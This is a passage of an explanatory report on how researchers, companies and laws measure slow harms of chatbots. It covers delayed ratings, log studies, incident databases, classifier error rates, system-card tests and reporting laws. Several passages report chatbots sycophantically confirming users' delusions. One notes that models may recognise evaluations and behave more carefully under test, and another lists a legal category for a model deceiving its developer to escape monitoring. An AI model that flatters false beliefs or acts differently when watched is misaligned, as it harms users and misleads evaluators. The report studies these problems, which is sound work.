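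The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in conversations where people had acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgements and there were signs that this had gone wrong. Some had sent a partner or relative messages written by the model, and then told it, "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The ratings are low partly because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Still, they show that some users think less of the model once they recognise a bad result, as participants in the *RLHS* shopping study did.

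The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations where users had adopted false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that some people had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Most said they still held these beliefs and expressed no regret.

A serious problem with asking users to judge an answer again later is that they may still not know it harmed them. Suppose conversations with a chatbot harm 100 people. Forty send a message that ruins a friendship, and sixty come to believe that their neighbours are spying on them. A month later, the company asks all of them whether the chatbot helped. The forty have had an angry reply and say no. The sixty have seen nothing that contradicts their belief, and some think the chatbot saved them, so they say yes. The company finds only 40 of the 100 harms. If it trains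 on the new ratings, the model will write fewer reckless messages but learn to confirm more suspicions.

Waiting longer helps only if events correct the belief. A traveller will discover an impossible train connection on the day of travel, but no such event will correct someone who thinks that his neighbours have hidden every trace. The company would need a judge who does not share the belief, such as a clinician who reads the conversation or a relative who knows the neighbours. Chandra and colleagues' model predicts the same difficulty. Sharma and colleagues found it among real users but could not measure how often it occurs, because their method detects regret or belief only if the user mentions it in the same conversation.

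High user ratings do not necessarily shape a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model select the best. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. Users who click thumbs-up appear to favour disempowering answers. The preference model did not, but it also did little to select against them.

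### Following the same users through their logs

Researchers have to link each person's conversations over time to see whether people change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* with 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and about 813,000 of their conversations from April to September 2024. Their data began in January, but they excluded anyone who appeared in the first three months so that most remaining users would be new. They also drew a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations from each day to represent everyone using the service at that time.

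In the daily samples, the share of conversations in which users looked up simple facts fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while the share in which they asked for a piece of text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Messages also became about 1.5 times as complex, judged by sentence length. These changes suggest that users were learning, but the messages of individual users became only 6–10% more complex, and these users tried 10–30% fewer kinds of task as time went on.

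New users explain most of the difference. Suppose that 100 people ask for text in 5% of their conversations, and then 100 new users join who ask for it in 15% of theirs. The average doubles to 10%, although nobody's behavior has changed. Similarly, a company that saw its average conversation become more emotional could wrongly conclude that its chatbot was making people more attached, when more people who wanted companionship had signed up.

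Hicke and Tomlinson also found that, even in their earliest conversations, the heaviest users wrote more complex messages and used Copilot more for professional and creative work than people who soon stopped using it. Differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. This is another reason to be wary of studies that compare the two groups and attribute the difference to the chatbot.

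The finding of stability applies only to how people use Copilot, not to how they feel or what they can do without it. Someone could ask for the same kind of help every week for six months while gradually losing the ability to manage alone.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found similarly firm habits in how people phrase their requests. They analysed the opening messages of 139,535 sessions by 7,955 users of WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. They separated what each user asked for from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me", and counted how many distinct kinds of each had appeared by session i:

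kinds of request ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

kinds of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 sessions, the average user had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of wording, most of which appeared within the first five sessions. Users did not converge on the same wording, so they were not all discovering one best way to write prompts.

People may change these habits when they switch to a new model. Among 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available, their wording changed more at the switch than it had over their last few sessions with the old model. A study that follows people across a model update may therefore capture new experimenting that has little to do with how long they have used chatbots.

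Zhu and colleagues also examined how long people stayed, using a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live:

log(T) = β₀ + β₁d + σε

T is the number of days a person keeps using the chatbot, and d measures how varied their wording was at the start, with 0 meaning identical messages. β₀ is a constant, and σε covers everything else. For the first five sessions, the coefficient on d, β₁, was 5.70, so each increase of 0.01 in d goes with about 5.9% more days of use (e^0.057 ≈ 1.059).

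Zhu and colleagues suggest guiding early use but do not claim that experimenting causes people to stay longer. People who already have many uses for a chatbot might both vary their wording and stay longer, so encouraging newcomers to experiment might not improve retention.

WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resemble the heaviest users of Copilot, and that some of the "conversations" are programs sending the same prompt repeatedly. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so someone who uses a phone and a laptop can appear as two people who each left early, and a family sharing a connection can appear as one person with changeable habits. The Copilot study identified people more reliably, through accounts and browser cookies, and its similar finding makes the result about stable habits more credible.

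### People who left and life outside the chat

Zhu and colleagues had to exclude anyone with three or fewer sessions, because that is too short a history to show a habit forming. Most long-term analyses of logs make similar exclusions, and the people they lose are not a random group. This creates survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about everyone from those who remain. For example, if 1,000 people start using a chatbot and those who like it least stop, the average rating among the remaining users will rise even if nobody's opinion changes.

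| | Rate it 4 out of 10 | Rate it 8 out of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 600 | 6.4 |
| After three months | 100 | 500 | 7.3 |

The average rises by almost a point because most of the unhappy users have left. An analyst can avoid this by comparing only users present at both times, but the result then describes only those who stayed.

A retention table counts the people who left but doesn't record why. Someone may have switched to a competitor, or become so unwell that they stopped using their phone. Zhu and colleagues say their data cannot explain silent quitting. Any dataset also has an end date, as Hicke and Tomlinson note, so a user who seems to have left in September may have come back in October.

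For people who keep using a chatbot, the log contains only what they choose to type. Someone may write every night about being lonely without mentioning the friends he sees each weekend, or ask only for recipes while his marriage falls apart. Sharma and colleagues could identify a harmful action only when the user came back to the same conversation and described it. People who are ashamed of a message they sent, or who blame themselves, may never go back to describe what happened.

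Without random assignment, even a complete record of a person's chats and life would leave it uncertain whether the chatbot caused any changes in that person's life. Companies already assign users at random in their A/B tests. They could also send a short survey about life outside the chat to a random sample from both groups, including people who have stopped using the chatbot.

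## Incident reports and monitoring after release

Incident reporting starts when somebody notices a harm, suspects that a chatbot contributed, and tells the company, a regulator or a journalist. Trials and surveys start instead with people who use a chatbot and then observe what happens to them. An incident here is a reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

Incident reports can reveal harms that are too rare for a trial to detect. If a chatbot triggers a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including no such case. But incident reports do not show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

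### From an event to a usable signal

Six things have to happen before a report changes a product. Somebody has to detect the harm and report it. Somebody else has to pick out the serious reports (triage), judge whether the chatbot was a cause of the harm, and estimate how often such harm occurs among users. Then the people who control the product have to respond.

OpenAI was slow to respond to warning signs in 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March its leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. That month, OpenAI and MIT published their four-week trial, in which heavier users fared worse. The trial gave safety researchers the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and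 that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed and was revived only months later, after reports of severe cases. The doubts about rigor were reasonable, since the trial had not randomly assigned hours of use. Still, a break reminder takes little work to add and is easy to withdraw, so the company could have tested one on a share of users despite the weak evidence.

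Drug regulators have decades of experience with this kind of evidence. They collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and these reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. One way around this is to compare shares of reports:

reporting ratio = share of reports on this product that mention the harm ÷ the same share for other products

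Suppose a database holds 200 reports about chatbot A, 40 of which concern delusions, and 1,000 reports about other chatbots, 50 of which concern delusions. The shares are 20% and 5%, so delusions are four times as common in reports about chatbot A. That is a reason to investigate chatbot A even if its number of users is secret, but it is not proof, because one newspaper story about chatbot A could have prompted most of the 40 reports.

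To judge whether a drug caused a particular patient's symptoms, assessors ask whether the symptoms began after the patient started the drug, eased when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient started again. Chat logs are dated, so assessors could ask the same questions about a chatbot. The answers would be less clear, because a person who is becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness.

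With so many users, some incidents are also likely to follow chatbot use by coincidence. Suppose that two in 10,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year. Among 100 million users, 20,000 would have one even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have used a chatbot in the days before. A few dozen alarming cases therefore cannot show that the number has risen. Researchers can investigate a suspected drug effect using prescription and medical records. A similar study of chatbots would need cooperation from both the companies that hold usage records and the health services that hold medical records.

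### Databases, newspapers and lawsuits

The public AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event or issue under one entry. One entry includes the New York Times investigation, OpenAI's post about users in distress and a Wired story about the hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users who, according to its headline, may show signs of a manic or psychotic crisis every week. Another entry may concern a single death, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. This saves labour but misses harms that newspapers don't report, such as someone gradually ceasing to see her friends.

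Reporters can look for cases themselves. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The true number is probably higher, because the newspaper could count only people it heard about. The count has no comparison group, so it does not show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. Such reporting is useful mainly for its detail, since reporters can read transcripts and talk to relatives.

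Lawsuits capture an even narrower set of cases. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported seven lawsuits in California after the Times investigation. Each lawsuit needs an injury that a court can recognise, somebody willing to sue and usually a lawyer who thinks the case can succeed, so lawsuits are more likely to involve deaths and hospital stays than lost friendships. But a court can order a company to hand over records that no journalist could get. Many cases settle before a court decides what caused the harm.

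The same person can also appear in several sources. The Times count includes Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussions with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, so adding up newspaper counts, lawsuits and database entries would count him more than once.

### OpenAI's scans of conversations

A company can search its own conversations for problems that users never report to anyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first public estimates from such a search for ChatGPT.

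| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of 100 million weekly users, 0.07% is 70,000 people and 0.15% is 150,000. The same user can appear in more than one row. OpenAI calls the figures initial and warns that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

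The estimates measure what people write, not how ChatGPT affects them. As OpenAI points out, mental illness exists in every society, so some of the 0.07% would be unwell without a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT increases that number, researchers would need to know the rate of mental illness among similar people who don't use it.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. The share of users affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show signs of it every week, to about 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people do each week. As with Anthropic's counts of conversations, only records linked by user can show which is closer. OpenAI describes recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, and its work on this so far covers self-harm and harm to others.

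OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies to signs of emotional reliance by about 80%. It did not publish a second estimate of attachment, so the update's effect on users is unknown.

### Why small errors matter at low rates

False alarms, which can outnumber real cases even when 1% of conversations show a sign, are a bigger problem at the rates OpenAI reports. The share of users that a classifier flags is

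flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true share of users with the problem, s is the proportion of them that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Suppose that p is 0.07%, so that 700 in a million users have the problem, and that the classifier catches 90% of them.

| False alarm rate (f) | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flagged share | Flagged users who are real cases |
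|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 1.06% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 0.07% | 86% |

A classifier that is right about 99.9% of unaffected users would still more than double the apparent size of the problem. A company can correct for this if it knows the error rates:

p = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

But the correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, f. Suppose the classifier flags 0.07% of users and again catches 90% of real cases. With no false alarms, the true share is 0.078%. With a false alarm rate of 0.03% it is 0.044%, and with 0.06% it is only 0.011%. An uncertainty in f of six users in 10,000 changes the estimate sevenfold. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for ChatGPT.

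Measuring such low error rates takes a lot of work. Reviewers would have to check about 30,000 unaffected users and find no false alarms to be 95% confident that f is below 0.01%. They can instead check a sample of flagged users, which directly shows what share are real cases, but this doesn't find the cases the classifier missed. If one unflagged user in 10,000 has the problem, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 10,000 unflagged users to find one missed case.

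Errors can also create a false trend. If the true share stays at 0.05% but a new version of the classifier raises the false alarm rate from 0.03% to 0.05%, the flagged share rises from 0.075% to 0.095%, and the problem seems to have grown by more than a quarter.

Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a company may reasonably choose a classifier that raises many false alarms in order to miss fewer people in danger. If it uses the same classifier to estimate how many users are in danger, it has to correct for the false alarms.

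### Detecting trends in public posts

Outsiders can't search ChatGPT's logs, but they can read its users' public posts. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. It also introduced PuLSE, a method for spotting changes in such posts as they happen.

PuLSE finds topics in posts without being given a list of harms to look for. One program turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each list from a small number of recurring components, which usually correspond to topics. A language model then reads example posts and names each topic.

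As new posts arrive, PuLSE runs two kinds of test. One checks whether the topics still describe the posts well. When they don't, the program learns a new set, which happened three times in the three years. The other follows a topic that a person has chosen and checks whether

share of new posts on the topic ≤ 1.05 × its past share

PuLSE raises an alert when the posts give strong evidence against this. Repeating an ordinary significance test every day will eventually produce a false alarm, so Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit (here 10%) however long the monitoring continues.

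When PuLSE processed the old posts in chronological order, its earliest alert about using ChatGPT for therapy was dated 29 October 2024, five and a half months after the launch of GPT-4o and about six months before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. The share of forum posts about therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and the share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

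Both began to rise faster around the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. But Dai and colleagues allowed the slopes of the trend lines to change only on the dates of twelve major releases, so a rise that began with the memory feature OpenAI introduced in April 2024 could appear to start with GPT-4o. They do not claim to have shown a cause.

The October date also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers chose to follow therapy after it had become a public concern. With the first set of topics, learned in early 2023, no test raised an alert, probably because the therapy topic was too poorly defined. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but it is unclear whether anyone would have seen them as a warning. By late 2024, newspapers were already describing therapy as a growing use of chatbots, and OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its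 system card for GPT-4o that August. PuLSE would have added evidence that the use was growing, when most press coverage consisted of personal stories.

More posts about therapy do not necessarily mean more harm. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% told a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The number of posts about therapy is also only a rough measure of emotional reliance. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and the 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both.

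### Complaints and ordinary use

In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, 1,332 posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the loss of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. Dai and colleagues found that 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. They cite a study by OpenAI's economists that classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about companionship or social and emotional issues, and they see the gap as some evidence that these uses have a large impact.

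Both figures can be right, since one is a share of complaints and the other a share of messages, but neither shows how many people depend on ChatGPT. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users talk to ChatGPT mainly for company, and an update upsets 10 of them and 23 of the other 980 enough to post about it. People who use it for company are then 2% of users but write 30% of the complaints. The share of messages also differs from the share of users, because a programmer who sends 200 messages a day counts for far more than someone who writes a few lines each evening.

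A few determined protesters are unlikely to explain the forum's trends. About half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time, and people averaged 1.5 posts each, compared with about ten per account in Wu's collection of #keep4o posts. However, Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more educated than the general population.

People also tend to post about what is new or upsetting. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, perhaps because using ChatGPT for it had become routine, or because programmers had moved to other forums. Users might likewise stop posting about dependence if they came to regard it as normal.

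### What companies must report by law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some companies to report incidents. The table shows the status of each law as of December 2026.

| Law | What the company reports | When it applies | Does growing dependence count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if it leads to serious harm, and most chatbots fall outside |
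| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Since August 2025 | Only if it leads to serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | From January 2027 | No |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Crisis referrals and suicide protocols | Yearly reports from July 2027 | No |

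The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life (post-market monitoring) and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. The law was published on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing EU product law. Companies that built the system on their own general-purpose model will report incidents to the European AI Office.

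The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Growing dependence would qualify only if it caused serious illness, and the company would have to link that illness to its system. The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports on 26 September 2025 (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). When it proposed the amending law, the Commission still listed guidance on the subject as under preparation.

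Post-market monitoring suits slow harms better than incident reporting does, because no incident has to trigger it. A provider could use it to measure users' skills or dependence every few months. But a general chatbot that people use for companionship is not normally classed as a high-risk system, so the duty to monitor would rarely apply where dependence is most likely.

Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply, including a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to a person's physical or mental health. A company could therefore have to report a hospital stay for psychosis if it has reason to think its model contributed, but probably not a gradual loss of friends.

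California's SB 53 concerns much larger disasters. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

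A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise from help with weapons of mass destruction, from certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. Dependence that hundreds of people developed in separate conversations would meet neither condition.

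Under California's SB 53, developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file reports. The law covers few companies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known to meet the law's definition of a frontier developer. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

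New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The bill text from the New York State Senate lists the same four kinds of incident, so it also excludes growing dependence. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours from when a developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. A large developer that fails to report one risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

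California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The report "shall include only the information listed" (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), which leaves out the number of users. The public will get the number of referrals but not the rate per user, and a rise could mean more distress, more users or a more sensitive classifier.

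An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits. The final law contains none of these requirements, and neither version required operators to report on dependence.

Another California law, signed on 10 September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Because the law limits time with chatbots directly, researchers could compare teenagers just below and just above the age limit, before and after it takes effect, which could show whether less time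 with a chatbot changes their sleep, schoolwork or friendships.

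## What developers and outside evaluators do in practice

The law requires few measurements of harms that develop slowly, so developers mostly decide for themselves what to measure. A company can study long-term effects once and publish the result, repeat a measurement for every new model, or refuse to release a model that does badly on it. The table shows which of these steps companies have taken for some of the main measurements.

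| What the company measures | Example | Level of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and dependence over four weeks | OpenAI with MIT, 2025 | Published once |
| Share of users showing signs of attachment | OpenAI, October 2025 | Published once |
| Signs of disempowerment in conversations | Anthropic, 2026 | Published once |
| Changes over five days of use | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Published once |
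| New answers in conversations where users had reported an error | OpenAI, September and October 2026 | Routine |
| Replies to simulated users in distress or at risk of dependence | OpenAI, September and October 2026 | Routine, and possibly a condition of release |

The studies of real people over time are all in the "published once" group. The routine tests score the model's answers.

### Studies published once

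A one-off study measures the effects of the model people were using at the time. OpenAI ran its trial with MIT on GPT-4o, which it has since retired from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced another default model for free users that August. To learn whether people become more or less dependent on the new model, OpenAI would have to run the trial again.

Anthropic used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations, so it could repeat the analysis more cheaply than if people had done the classifying. But a repeat would still miss most loss of skill, because Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if someone needed it to see the facts accurately, make their own value judgements or act on their values. A student who can no longer write an essay without help would usually not count.

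Mitchell and colleagues, a team led from Google, point out that psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers have done most of the long-term work, while language model developers have concentrated on evaluating text. They want developers to treat the model as an intervention and measure its effects on people, as a medical trial would. One shortcut is to have a program estimate users' loneliness or dependence from their messages instead of giving them a questionnaire. A company could then run the measurement on its logs after every release. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are only weak approximations, and that programs that have not been properly validated may measure something else.

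### Tests that companies repeat for new models

Developers publish their routine tests in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The table covers four cards from 2026.

| Model | Date | What the company scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Replies about suicide and self-harm, among other topics | Some replies worse than earlier models' |
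| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Replies on user wellbeing and child safety | Similar to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Replies to simulated users, including a test of emotional reliance | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | Replies on user wellbeing, among other topics | Mixed compared with Mythos 5 |

None of these tests tracks users after the conversation ends. The table of contents in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has dozens of headings on topics such as hacking, deception and health, but none on measuring the same users over time.

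Some tests measure less than their names imply. In October 2025, OpenAI created a test called Emotional Reliance and used it to compare two versions of its GPT-5 Instant model. Another model checked whether each reply broke the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The test measures whether the model encourages dependence in ways those rules forbid, not whether users become dependent.

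For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a more demanding version in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and the conversation changes in response to the model's replies. OpenAI says this helps to find problems that emerge only over a long exchange. This improves on scoring one reply to a fixed conversation, but it still covers only a single conversation, so it doesn't simulate a user who comes back the next day, loses touch with friends or tries to cut down on using the model.

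OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policies, which can make conversations look safer than they are. Suppose 98% of messages comply and each conversation contains 20 of them. If the other 2% are spread at random, about a third of conversations contain at least one violation (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). If the violations are concentrated in a few conversations, the compliance rate is still 98%, but fewer users see a violation and those who do see several.

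Anthropic also relies on tests with invented situations. For its Claude 4.5 models, these included users in crisis asking for details of self-harm methods. The three models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of the requests with a clear risk. Scores this high leave little room to show further improvement, and they don't measure how people felt a month later.

A newer difficulty is that models may recognise when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the seven safety findings at the top of OpenAI's November system card, none of which concerns users' reliance on the model. One finding is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. If the model can also tell simulated users from real ones, it may treat the simulated ones more carefully.

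### A routine test that uses hindsight

One test in the GPT-6 Astra card does use information that people may have learned later. OpenAI takes conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer instead. It then checks whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The contents lists of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, include the same test, so it seems to be routine.

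This is a limited form of delayed grading. Some users may have noticed the mistake at once, while others may have found it only when they tried to use the answer, and OpenAI does not separate these cases. The test also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. But it shows that a company can turn what users learned later into a standard test. OpenAI could build a similar test from advice that users came back to complain about, although the right advice would be harder to determine.

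Companies can add a new test quickly when it scores text. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published on 23 September, presents a set of realistic mental health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Two weeks later, the system card for the updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna included the benchmark. The experts' involvement makes the grading more credible, but the benchmark still scores what the model writes rather than how it affects users over time.

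### Can a bad result stop a release?

Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests of other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to block releases. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. The promise covers personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false things as facts). It applies even if the evidence is indirect or consists of testers' impressions, and even if an A/B test looks good. Worrying results from a trial of long-term use could therefore, in principle, stop a release. OpenAI did not say how bad a result would have to be, and did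 not promise to run such trials. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and give feedback, which could reveal problems that take longer to appear if they used the model for long enough.

There is good evidence that OpenAI now runs the tests. It said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy to its release checks, and it added an emotional reliance test in October. There is much weaker evidence that a bad result would stop a release. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance, so its release does not show whether OpenAI would keep its promise if a popular model was ready on schedule but worse for its users.

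Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 come closer to a test case. Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and released it after largely fixing the problems by changing the system prompt in its own chatbot, Claude.ai. This shows that a bad result can change what a company ships. The response was reasonable if the new instructions worked, but they protect only people who use Claude.ai, because other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions.

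For other risks, developers do block a model's use until it passes certain tests. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass new alignment tests before its own staff could use it widely, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. An alignment failure in such a model might do serious damage within hours. A gradual loss of skill gives a company more time to react, which is one argument for studying it after release instead of before.

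Frequent releases also leave little time for a trial. OpenAI published cards or appendices for new or updated models on 3 September, 22 September, 7 October, 26 October and 17 November 2026, the last being the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The longest gap was 22 days, so a four-week trial that began with one release would have ended after the next one. A company could instead keep a random group of users on the old model for a few months and use the results to decide whether to keep the new one.

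### What outside evaluators can see

The UK AI Security Institute took part in two of the largest trials with real people, one on friendly chatbots and one on personal advice. Its contributions to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, however, cover alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. The trials used Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, which were already available, so their results could inform general policy but not the decision to release either model.

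To make their tests realistic, evaluators need to know how people talk to chatbots. Transluce, a non-profit research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions, including some from Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how real users seek mental health support. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how their chatbot apps differ from the programming interfaces that most evaluators use. These differences matter because a safety fix may exist only in the app, as with Claude Mythos 5.

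Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. The evaluation is very broad, with more than a million messages in total and an average of about 650 conversations for each version of a model. But the conversations average around 20 messages, counting both sides, which is short compared with months of real use.

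An outside test can also reach a different conclusion from the developer's. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of its tests for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance. In October, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the group Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still be unsafe for children. Both concern the chatbot's behaviour, so they don't show whether teenagers who use it for a school year sleep less or see their friends less.

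University researchers have three main ways to get real conversations, and each gives a partial view. They can work with a company, as MIT did with OpenAI, but then the company influences which questions they can answer. They can offer a free chatbot and record its use, as WildChat did, but its users are unusual. They can also ask people to donate their chats, but only about half of the participants in the two-week withdrawal experiment did so, even though they had already agreed to let researchers block their assistants.

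### The reasons companies give

Privacy is the main reason for not following individual users over time. Sharma and colleagues write that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. The concern is serious because a year of one person's conversations may reveal an illness or an affair, but it does not rule out all long-term research. OpenAI has linked survey answers to usage records, and researchers have used Microsoft's Copilot data to follow accounts over six months. A company could recruit and pay a few thousand users who agree to be followed.

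Companies also keep some details secret for security. In its report on dots, its always-on personal agents, OpenAI says it left out information about safeguards that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold how a monitoring system works, but it would not justify withholding how many users still return after three months or how many say they have tried to cut down their use, because attackers could not use either figure. Competitors, though, might find return rates useful.

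OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, test conversations and graders change. Readers therefore cannot simply plot the emotional reliance scores from several cards to see whether the problem is shrinking. OpenAI could solve this by keeping a small part of each test the same from year to year.

OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it thought the change would be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. An unannounced update can ruin an outside study following users at the time. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

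### Agents that act for their users

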